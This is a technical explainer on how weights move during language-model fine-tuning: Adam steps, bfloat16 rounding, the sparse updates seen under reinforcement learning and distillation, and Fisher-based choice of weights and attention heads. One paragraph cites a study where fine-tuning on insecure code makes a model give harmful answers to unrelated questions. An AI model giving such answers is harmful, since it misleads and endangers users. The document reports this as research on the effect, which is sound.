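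Weight decay moves a parameter even when its gradient is zero. At each step, AdamW also subtracts $\alpha\lambda\theta$ from a parameter $\theta$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the learning rate of the earlier example, a weight loses about 0.1% of its value over 1,000 steps. A weight of 1 with a score of zero would move by about 0.001, more than 50 times as far as the alternating parameter with a score of 1.

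Learning rates can also differ between layers or matrices. Under Adam, a layer with half the learning rate moves about half as far, and a frozen layer doesn't move at all, whatever its score. Some training recipes set each matrix's learning rate according to its width, so differences in how far matrices move may partly come from their learning rates.

Whether a change counts as large also depends on whether it is measured in absolute terms or relative to the weight's size. *Learning in Curved Weight Space* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of two weights, 0.004 and 0.4, which receive Adam updates of similar size. A net change of 0.01 is 250% of the smaller weight and 2.5% of the larger one. This difference in weight size alone can make rankings by absolute and relative change differ.

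### Gradients change along the way

Researchers usually compute a score at one checkpoint, often the model before fine-tuning. A large gradient at that point may not last. Consider two parameters that don't interact, each with a loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, (\theta - \theta^*)^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature and $\theta^*$ the best value.

| | Curvature | Distance to the best value | Initial gradient | Initial squared gradient |
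|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter A | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Parameter B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

A has four times the score of B. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001, A reaches its best value in about 100 steps and then stays close to it, so its net change is about 0.001. After 1,000 steps, B is still moving toward its best value and has changed by nearly 0.01.

The distance from a parameter's current value to its best value is the gradient divided by the curvature. If a parameter scores high because the loss curves steeply around its current value, a short move may be enough to reach the best value. This matters most for the Fisher, which approximates curvature. A high Fisher score is read as sensitivity because a small change to the parameter has a large effect, which is also a reason to expect the parameter to change less during training.

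Interactions can have the opposite effect, because a parameter that starts with no gradient may gain one as other parameters move. In the fine-tuning example, training on $b$ bent the path towards $a$. The LoRA matrix $A$ would also score zero at the start, because it has no gradient until $B$ has changed.

### Updates too small to store

The computer must also be able to represent the new value. Developers often store the weights of language models as 16-bit numbers in the bfloat16 format. One bit gives the sign, eight give the power of two, and seven give the position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits allow 128 equally spaced values from one power of two up to the next, and the spacing doubles at each higher power of two.

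A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ and $2^{-5}$, where bfloat16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. An update of 0.000001 is less than a hundredth of that spacing, so the weight rounds back to its old value. After 1,000 such updates the weight should have moved by 0.001, or about eight spacings, but if it is stored only in bfloat16, it hasn't moved. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the parameter whose gradient is always 1 would also be stuck, because an update must exceed half a spacing, about 0.00006, to change the stored value.

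The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, called a master copy. The optimiser adds its updates to this copy, where small updates can accumulate, and the program rounds the copy to bfloat16 for each calculation. If a weight starts exactly on a bfloat16 value, its rounded copy keeps that value for about 61 updates of 0.000001 and then jumps to the next one. Without the master copy, training can lose most updates, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports for vision-language-action models, which control robots.

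Rounding helps explain why reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models. The remaining weights may still have been important to the task and had nonzero gradients.

Miahi and Belilovsky looked at single steps instead. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003. On average, about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value after a step as before it, yet about 99% had a non-zero gradient. To change the rounded value of a weight $w$ in one step, an update has to be roughly $|w|/256$ or larger, unless the master copy is already near a rounding boundary. An Adam update is about as large as the learning rate,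 so it is usually too small for any weight above

$$256 \times 0.000003 \approx 0.0008.$$

Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were larger than this. The effects of the learning rate further support this explanation. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the rate from zero over the first 20 steps of training, and the share of unchanged weights was lowest around the step at which the rate reached its full value. Higher learning rates also left fewer weights unchanged.

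Those updates were only delayed if the main runs kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and lost if they didn't. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its introduction describes a 32-bit copy, but an appendix refers to the main runs as pure bfloat16. A separate run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did use a 32-bit copy, which lets small updates add up, and more than 99.4% of its weights still looked unchanged after each step. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 updates in the same direction before its rounded value changes.

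Rounding alone can't explain that run, though. Half of the model's weights are smaller than 0.018, where bfloat16 values are at most 0.00012 apart. If each of these weights moved steadily by the full learning rate, it would reach a new value at least once every 41 steps or so, and at least 1.2% of all the model's weights would change at each step. In fact fewer than 0.6% did. The updates must have been smaller than the learning rate, or must often have cancelled out, as they do when noise dominates the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky list cancellation as a contributing cause, but they assume, without measuring it, that the ratio $|\hat m|/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is usually close to 1.

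*Why RL Updates Look Sparse* makes the related argument that bfloat16 hides the smallest updates and so exaggerates training's existing tendency to favor certain regions. If so, the weights that visibly change still give some indication of where learning is concentrated, but the others may have changed too.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) objects to using one fixed tolerance to count changed weights, because the spacing of bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are about 0.000008 apart, so with a tolerance of 0.00001 a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. By the paper's own test, which accounts for the spacing, only 36.3% of the weights in one model with 1.5 billion parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning.

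### Measuring movement directly

The average signed gradient, taken over batches like those in training, is the natural quantity for predicting how a parameter moves under gradient descent. Its ratio to the standard deviation of the batch gradients shows how consistent their direction is, and also predicts the size of Adam's steps. Small ratios take a lot of data to measure. If the mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the estimated mean is typically two standard errors from zero only after 400 batches.

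The optimiser's actual step is a better measure of change because it includes the effects of momentum, clipping, weight decay and each layer's learning rate. A researcher can copy the weights before a step and subtract the copy from the new weights afterwards, using the 32-bit master weights if they exist. Adding up these differences gives a parameter's exact net change, while adding up their absolute values gives the length of its path, which can be large even when the parameter ends where it started.

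The first training step can partly predict how a model's output will change later. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf took minus the sign of the initial gradient as the first Adam step and computed how much it would raise the log-probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one. Across questions, this forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes over up to 375 steps of fine-tuning. Much of the agreement arises because the answers to some questions shift easily under any fine-tuning, including training on the same code presented as teaching material. The study also measured changes in the output of only one model, so it doesn't show that the first step predicts the net change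 of individual weights.

After training, the difference between the final and initial weights shows how much each weight moved, so there is no need to predict it. This difference can be reported per weight, relative to the size of the weight, or for a whole component. It doesn't show why a weight moved. To find that out, a researcher has to divide each update among its possible causes, such as different tasks or parts of the loss.

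Under gradient descent, the update is easy to split among the parts of the gradient, because it is the sum of those parts times $-\alpha$. Adam's updates don't add up this way, because Adam divides by the accumulator. Suppose that two tasks contribute gradients of +3 and −2 to a parameter at the first step. The total is +1, so Adam moves the parameter by $-\alpha$. Applying Adam to each task separately would give $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$, which add up to zero.

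Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, correct for this by keeping a separate first moment for each part $c$ of the gradient and dividing all of them by the same accumulator:

$$m_t^{(c)} = \beta_1\, m_{t-1}^{(c)} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t^{(c)}, \qquad \Delta\theta_t^{(c)} = -\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{m_t^{(c)}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

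The first moment is a weighted sum of gradients, so the separate first moments add up to the ordinary one. The parts $\Delta\theta_t^{(c)}$ therefore add up to the step that Adam takes. In the example, the two tasks now account for $-3\alpha$ and $+2\alpha$.

Rofin and colleagues used the method to study why language models learn features that don't help to predict the next token. For a given position in the text, they split the gradient into three parts: the effect of that position's representation on the next prediction, its effect on later predictions, and everything that reaches the shared weights without passing through that representation. They then calculated how far each part of each update moved a feature towards its value in the final model. This requires knowing the final model, so they trained every network twice, with the same starting weights and the same order of data.

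One of the networks learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the network represents their contents anyway. For these squares, the contribution from the next prediction was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74). Later predictions contributed between 0.55 and 3.05, and the shared weights between 2.93 and 9.91. These two contributions explain how a network can learn features that the next move doesn't require, though the experiment used only one random seed. The method is also impractical for large language models because it requires training twice.

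The division describes the updates that happened but doesn't predict what would happen if one of the causes were absent. Without the task that contributed −2, the gradient in the example would be +3, but Adam's first step would still be $-\alpha$, not the $-3\alpha$ that the method assigns to the other task. To find out how far a parameter would move without a task, a researcher has to retrain the model without that task.

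## How well does the Fisher predict where language models learn?

Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can improve a language model while leaving most of its stored weights unchanged. If we could predict which weights will change, we could train only those. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, argue that the diagonal Fisher identifies them. Their theorem and experiments connect the Fisher to gradients, but its link to the weights that change is much weaker.

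### How few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. They counted two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers, left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices.

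Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. With one reinforcement-learning method, the resulting model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained model, and 90.5% of the two models' final weights matched.

The training data seemed to have the most effect on how many weights changed. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left 81.4% unchanged when the model had first been fine-tuned on similar data, but about 7% when it had not. Removing a penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it).

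On-policy distillation also leaves most weights unchanged. A student model generates an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token of that answer, so the student gets feedback at every token instead of one reward at the end. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, measured seven models trained this way and found 63.7% to 83.0% of the weights unchanged under the same tolerance. Sparse rewards are therefore not the reason that few weights change.

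The table shows some of their results. The middle column gives the size of the whole change as a percentage of the size of the original weights. R1-Qwen is a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The names in brackets are of models produced by reinforcement learning or used as teachers.

| Training | Relative size of the change | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, reinforcement learning | 0.039% | 88.0% |
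| R1-Qwen, on-policy distillation (DeepScaleR) | 0.049% | 83.0% |
| R1-Qwen, reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 0.073% | 77.9% |
| R1-Qwen, on-policy distillation (JustRL) | 0.117% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy self-distillation | 0.173% | 63.7% |
| R1-Qwen, reinforcement learning (JustRL) | 0.497% | 34.7% |
| R1-Qwen, supervised fine-tuning (DeepScaleR) | 0.828% | 26.6% |

Models that moved further kept fewer of their weights unchanged, whatever the training method. Over all 13 comparisons in the study, the rank correlation between distance moved and the share of unchanged weights is −0.96. For example, JustRL was trained with reinforcement learning, but it moved almost seven times as far as DeepScaleR and kept only 34.7% of its weights unchanged. So the share of unchanged weights may mostly reflect how far training moved the model. Learning rates probably contribute, since developers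 usually choose higher ones for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

### From the Fisher to the gradient

Zhang and colleagues prove that a weight with a low Fisher has a small expected gradient. Let $g_i(x,y)$ be the log-likelihood gradient of weight $i$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and let $G_i$ be the expected gradient that training follows. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward $r(x,y)$ over the model's own answers. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

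$$G_i = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y r(x,y)\, \frac{\partial p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y)\, g_i(x,y) \right].$$

For each prompt, $g_i$ averages to zero over the model's answers. We can therefore subtract the prompt's average reward $\bar r(x)$ without changing the result. Writing $a = r - \bar r$ for what remains, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|G_i| = \left| \mathbb{E}[a\, g_i] \right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\, \sqrt{F_{ii}}.$$

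The first factor is the root mean square of the learning signal $a$, which is the same for every weight. The second is the square root of the true Fisher, computed on the model's own answers.

Supervised fine-tuning draws its answers from a fixed distribution $\nu$ instead. An average over $\nu$ equals an average over the model's answers with each weighted by $\nu/p_\theta$, so the same argument applies with a different signal. Zhang and colleagues also cover two kinds of distillation. One scores only the tokens the student sampled, and the other compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

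| Training | Learning signal $a$ |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $\nu(y \mid x)/p_\theta(y \mid x) - 1$ |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward minus the average reward for the prompt |
| Distillation on sampled tokens | Log of the teacher's probability for the answer over the student's, minus its average for the prompt |
| Distillation over the vocabulary | Sum over tokens of the teacher's probability over the student's, minus 1 |

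The earlier logistic example, in which the model gives output 1 a probability of 0.98 but every new label is 0, shows how much the gradient depends on the signal. The root of the Fisher is 0.14. The supervised signal is 49 for output 0 and −1 for output 1, with a root mean square of 7, so the bound is $7 \times 0.14 = 0.98$. If we instead reward the model for output 0, the signal has a root mean square of only 0.14, and the bound is 0.0196. With two possible outputs the bounds are exact, so the supervised gradient is fifty times as large as the reward gradient, even though the weight and its Fisher are the same. The reward gradient is smaller because reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives, and this model gives the right answer only 2% of the time.

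This agrees with the finding that a model's own correct answers change few weights. If the model is right a quarter of the time, supervised training on its correct answers has a signal with a root mean square of 1.7. For a single outside answer of 100 tokens, each of which the model gives a probability of one half, the root mean square is about $10^{15}$. The bound for supervised training on outside text is therefore so loose that it allows large gradients everywhere without predicting them.

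Even when the signal is moderate, the bound works in only one direction. The exact gradient is

$$G_i = \rho_i\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\, \sqrt{F_{ii}},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the signal and the log-likelihood gradient. A weight that changes the wording of answers but not their correctness can have a high Fisher and a correlation of zero, and the reward then gives it no expected gradient. A low Fisher rules out a large gradient when the signal is limited, but a high one doesn't guarantee it.

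### Why would most weights have a low Fisher?

For answers that the model generates, the Fisher of a whole answer is the expected sum of the Fishers of its tokens, since the products between different tokens average to zero. At one position, let $z_b$ be the logit of token $b$, $p_b$ its probability and $j_b = \partial z_b / \partial \theta_i$ its sensitivity to the weight. Differentiating the log-probability gives

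$$\frac{\partial \log p_b}{\partial \theta_i} = j_b - \sum_c p_c\, j_c,$$

which is the token's sensitivity minus the average sensitivity. Its mean square is the variance of the sensitivities, weighted by the model's probabilities. If a weight raises the logits of all likely tokens by the same amount, their probabilities hardly change and the weight has a low Fisher.

Zhang and colleagues give the example "She drank a cup of", where "tea" and "coffee" are both likely next words. Suppose their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and "the" has the remaining 0.1. A weight that raises both drinks' logits by one unit per unit of the weight has a token Fisher of 0.09. A weight that raises only the logit of "tea", at the same rate, has a token Fisher of 0.25. If the three words were equally likely, both weights would have a token Fisher of 0.22. The first weight scores low because the model puts most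 of its probability on two words whose logits the weight raises equally.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with about 1.7 billion parameters. They compared the average token Fisher with the value it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The ratio was 0.16 before reinforcement learning and 0.04 after 1,000 steps. They concluded that likely tokens tend to have similar sensitivities.

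However, a confident model would get a low ratio even if the sensitivities were unrelated. If they are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected token Fisher is

$$\sigma^2 \left( 1 - \sum_b p_b^2 \right).$$

This is about $0.1\,\sigma^2$ for a model that gives one token a probability of 0.95, and almost exactly $\sigma^2$ for equal probabilities over a large vocabulary. The ratio would then be about 0.1 even with no similarity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes the model's confidence as well as which tokens it favours. Shuffling the model's probabilities among the tokens would separate these two effects, because it keeps the confidence the same but breaks any link between the probabilities and the sensitivities.

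Neither cause explains the very large differences in score between weights. Excluding the top 0.05% of weights lowers the average token Fisher before training from 22.19 to 4.48 millionths, so those weights account for about 80% of the total. The top 5% account for about 92%.

### Do high-Fisher weights have the largest gradients?

To check the bound in practice, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training, once by Fisher and once by the size of the reward gradient. They estimated the Fisher from 800 mathematics prompts with one answer each, and the gradient from 300 other prompts with eight answers each. The top 1% of weights by Fisher contained 47.40% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% for a random choice. The relation is strong, but more than half of the weights with the largest gradients were outside the high-Fisher set. In a distillation experiment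 on a related model, the overlap for the top 1% was 35.66% at the start and 47.86% after 20 updates.

Part of the overlap could come from sampling error. The gradient estimate averages 2,400 answers, and its error for weight $i$ is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\, \sqrt{F_{ii}}}{\sqrt{2400}},$$

or 2% of the bound. This error is larger for weights with a higher Fisher. Such weights would therefore rise to the top of the gradient ranking even if every true gradient were zero. Using separate prompts for the Fisher doesn't prevent this. A useful control would be to shuffle the rewards among the eight answers to each prompt, which destroys the signal but keeps the noise, and to see how much of the overlap is left.

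The Fisher ranking was fairly stable. High-Fisher sets containing 0.05% to 5% of the model's weights kept between 71% and 78% of their initial members at later checkpoints. The true stability may be higher, because two Fisher estimates for the same model would also differ somewhat. The low-Fisher sets kept more than 98% of their members, but this is much weaker evidence of stability because a random set of the same size would share 95% or more.

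### Training only the high-Fisher weights

A weight with a large initial gradient may not stay useful throughout training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues chose the highest-scoring weights once, froze all the others and trained for 1,000 steps. They then compared the result with that of training the same number of randomly chosen weights. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over four training runs. The model scored 22.65% before training and 56.41% after training all its weights.

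| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher | Random | Share of the full gain kept with the Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.65 | 23.21 | 79.98% |
| 0.1% | 51.41 | 23.90 | 85.21% |
| 0.5% | 54.00 | 26.42 | 92.87% |
| 1% | 55.03 | 31.07 | 95.90% |
| 5% | 56.01 | 47.59 | 98.82% |

Keeping 85% of the improvement by training a thousandth of the weights is impressive. The weights were chosen using only the model's own answers, without rewards. The method also worked for distillation, where training the top 1% of weights kept 99.47% of the gain in average accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

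The comparison with random weights is not entirely fair. Every run in the table used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0000005, and Zhang and colleagues did not adjust that rate for the random sets. Because Adam's steps are all roughly the same size, the KL expansion predicts that a set of high-Fisher weights will shift the output much further than a random set at the same learning rate. Given how concentrated the Fisher is in this model, and ignoring interactions between weights, the squared shift would be about 1,600 times as large for the top 0.05% of weights as for a random 0.05%. The random weights may therefore have learned too slowly to reach their best performance.

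### Can random weights learn just as well?

Training a random subset of the weights can apparently work as well as training all of them, if the subset has its own learning rate. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*) trained random subsets of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics and on sorting names. Nearly all of 20 random subsets containing 1% of the weights matched or beat full training. Results stayed close to full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. Training also collapsed more often than usual with random subsets.

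The chosen learning rates follow a simple pattern. If every trained weight moves by $\alpha$ in the helpful direction, the loss falls by about $\alpha \sum_i |G_i|$. A random share $q$ of the weights supplies about a share $q$ of that sum, so training only those weights requires a learning rate of $\alpha/q$ to reduce the loss as fast as training all of them at $\alpha$. The table compares this rule with the rates for the larger model.

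| Share of weights trained | Learning rate used | Rate predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The rule is accurate to within a factor of two until performance starts to collapse, perhaps because the necessary steps become too large for a first-order estimate. By the same rule, the random 5% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment needed a learning rate 20 times higher, and the random 0.1% needed one 1,000 times higher. Their results show that high-Fisher weights learn faster at a given learning rate, but not that other weights can't learn. Adewuyi and colleagues tried only two structured choices, training the first layer or the last, so their results don't show that the choice of weights never matters. Nobody has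 yet settled the question by training Fisher and random subsets of the same model, each at its own best learning rate.

Adewuyi and colleagues use the full Fisher matrix to explain why random subsets succeed. They assume that only a few of its eigenvectors have large eigenvalues and that each eigenvector spreads over many weights. Under these assumptions, a random subset can reproduce the few directions that affect the output. They estimate that there are about 44 such directions, but they used only 150 gradients, so the estimate could not have exceeded 150. It is also far below the observed limit of 0.01% of the smaller model, which is about 49,000 weights, or a thousand times more than 44.

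The assumption of spread-out eigenvectors also conflicts with the concentration that Zhang and colleagues found. If no entry of any eigenvector exceeds $\mu/\sqrt{n}$ in a model with $n$ weights, then

$$F_{ii} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, v_{k,i}^2 \le \frac{\mu^2}{n} \sum_k \lambda_k,$$

which is $\mu^2$ times the average diagonal Fisher. But the top 0.05% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base average about 1,600 times the overall average, so $\mu$ would have to be at least 40. The guarantee for random subsets weakens with the square of $\mu$. Since the two studies used different models, this isn't a direct refutation, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why the random subsets worked.

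### Pretrained geometry and the optimiser

*The Path Not Taken* uses the structure of the pretrained weights to explain where models learn. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest patterns are the matrix's principal directions. According to the paper, reinforcement learning avoids these directions. In tasks where a model used tools over several turns, training left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the strongest directions only slightly. The paper predicts that methods built for supervised fine-tuning will work poorly in reinforcement learning if they concentrate on principal directions.

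Yu and colleagues found signs of the same preference in on-policy distillation. They marked the 10% of weights that contribute most to each matrix's principal directions, and the 10% closest to zero. Of the weights that visibly changed in R1-Qwen, 5.0% were in the principal group, while 36.7% were among those closest to zero. For supervised fine-tuning, which made larger changes, the figures were 8.8% and 11.8%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

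Rounding could produce much of this pattern, since small updates are more likely to survive it in weights near zero. Larger updates would survive in all weights, which fits the supervised results. Repeating the count with 32-bit weights would show how much of the pattern remains.

The account based on geometry also seems to conflict with the Fisher's predictions. Yu and colleagues summarise it as the claim that reinforcement learning moves towards regions of low curvature, whereas Zhang and colleagues find the largest gradients at weights with a high Fisher, which approximates curvature. Both can be right, since the first concerns the net change of whole matrices and the second concerns the gradients of single weights. Connecting them would require measuring how many of the weights that changed had a high Fisher before training. Zhang and colleagues compare the Fisher with gradients and with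 the results of training subsets, but not with the list of changed weights.

They acknowledge that their bound applies only to expected gradients of a model whose parameters stay fixed, and that extending it to accumulated changes would require accounting for gradient noise, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule.

*Do We Need Adam?* shows that switching only the optimiser, from plain gradient descent to AdamW, can make a huge difference to how many weights change. The Fisher before training can't explain that difference, because it is the same whichever optimiser we choose. But the Fisher should predict net changes better under plain gradient descent, where the bound on the gradient also limits the expected movement. Adam's normalisation removes much of that limit. Zhang and colleagues trained only with AdamW, so they didn't test this prediction.

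Individual weights may also be the wrong unit for locating what a model has learned. Yu and colleagues decomposed the change that distillation made to each matrix of R1-Qwen. They kept the strongest 1% of its directions, which can involve every weight in the matrix, and scaled them up to the size of the whole change. The model then scored 41.46% on AIME24, compared with 39.38% after normal distillation and 29.17% before it. The method doesn't work for every kind of training, since applying it to a change made by supervised training reduced accuracy to 1.67%.

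### Should we train high-Fisher weights or freeze them?

Some methods train only the weights with the highest Fisher, while others protect those weights from change. The first group usually computes the Fisher on the new task, where we want the model's answers to change, and the second on an old task, where we want to keep them. In both cases, a high Fisher means that a small step in a weight can change the answers.

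FISH Mask (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) trains only the weights with the highest Fisher scores for a task. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, apply the same idea to learning several tasks in a row. Before each new task, they compute the empirical Fisher from that task's examples and train the top 0.1% of the weights. They use no data from earlier tasks and rely on freezing the other 99.9% of the weights to preserve what the model already knew. Elastic Weight Consolidation, by contrast, lets every weight move but penalises each weight's movement in proportion to its Fisher on the old task.

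Wang and colleagues also explain why the argument for protecting weights doesn't carry over to selecting them. At the end of training on an old task, the average gradient is close to zero and the curvature determines the damage. At the start of a new task, the average gradient is usually far from zero, and it drives the learning. If we treat the new loss as a parabola with slope $\bar g_i$ and curvature $F_{ii}$, the best step for a weight has length $|\bar g_i|/F_{ii}$. Wang and colleagues divide this by $1/\sqrt{F_{ii}}$, the uncertainty in the weight's best value, and get

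$$S_i = \frac{|\bar g_i|}{\sqrt{F_{ii}}}.$$

The same ratio determines the size of Adam's steps. Like Kim's normalised score for attention heads, it is higher for weights whose gradients agree across examples. Wang and colleagues report that choosing weights by this ratio preserves old abilities better than choosing them by the Fisher alone.

If some data from the old task are available, we can weigh the new task's benefit against the old task's damage. Moving weight $i$ by $d$ changes the new loss by about $G_i d$ and raises the old loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_{ii}^{\text{old}} d^2$. The best step under equal weighting of the two losses reduces their sum by

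$$\frac{G_i^2}{2\, F_{ii}^{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 and an old Fisher of 10, while another has a gradient of 0.5 and an old Fisher of 0.1. Training the first reduces the sum by 0.05 and training the second reduces it by 1.25, so the second is the better weight to train, even though its gradient is half as large. This estimate ignores interactions between weights.

The two policies conflict when the same weights score high on both tasks. Freezing them protects the old task but leaves only slower-learning weights to train on the new one. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Iurada and colleagues that trains only the weights with the lowest Fisher sensitivity. The experiments with random subsets suggest that such weights may still learn if the learning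 rate is high enough. But a higher learning rate also changes the weights more, which could undo part of the protection.

### Choosing attention heads for reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues choose whole attention heads instead of single weights. They score each head by the norm of its average gradient before training, which is not a Fisher score because the Fisher averages squared gradients. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared gradients of the trained weights. Choosing the heads with the largest gradient norms therefore gives the fastest initial improvement for a fixed number of heads. Under Adam, which moves each weight by a similar amount, the sum of absolute gradients would be a closer measure of that improvement.

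They used reinforcement learning to train the top half, the bottom half or a random half of the heads. The table gives accuracy on test problems of the kind used in training. The top and bottom results are averages over three runs.

| Model and task | Before training | Top half | Bottom half | Random half | All attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 33.1 |
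| Qwen3-1.7B, following instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 65.1 |

The top half always beat the bottom half. It beat the random half in five of these six comparisons, losing only in mathematics on the smaller model. On harder or different test sets, it lost to the random half in two of six comparisons, both on the smaller model. So the ranking is more reliable for avoiding poor heads than for beating a random half, which already includes about half of the best heads.

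Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they checked whether the low-ranked weights needed a higher learning rate. Raising it for the bottom half helped in some cases, but that half generally still did worse than the top half. They did not report a similar search for the random half.

Shi and colleagues also compared gradient norms with the results of an earlier study that had trained one layer at a time. For five layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, the two rankings were identical. The researchers also call the agreement high for the other two models, but the rank correlation is only 0.6 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 for the 8-billion-parameter one. With five layers, correlations of that size often arise by chance.

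Head rankings were similar across tasks. This is a problem when a model learns one task after another, because the heads that would learn the second task fastest tend to be those the first task has already used. Shi and colleagues therefore assign separate heads to each task, and report that this reduces forgetting while still letting the model learn the new task. They show that, under gradient descent, training on task B can change the loss on task A at a rate no greater than the product of the two tasks' gradient norms on the trained heads. If training on A has just finished, A's gradient is close to zero, so the bound is too, but as the weights move away from that point, the increase in A's loss comes to depend on curvature.
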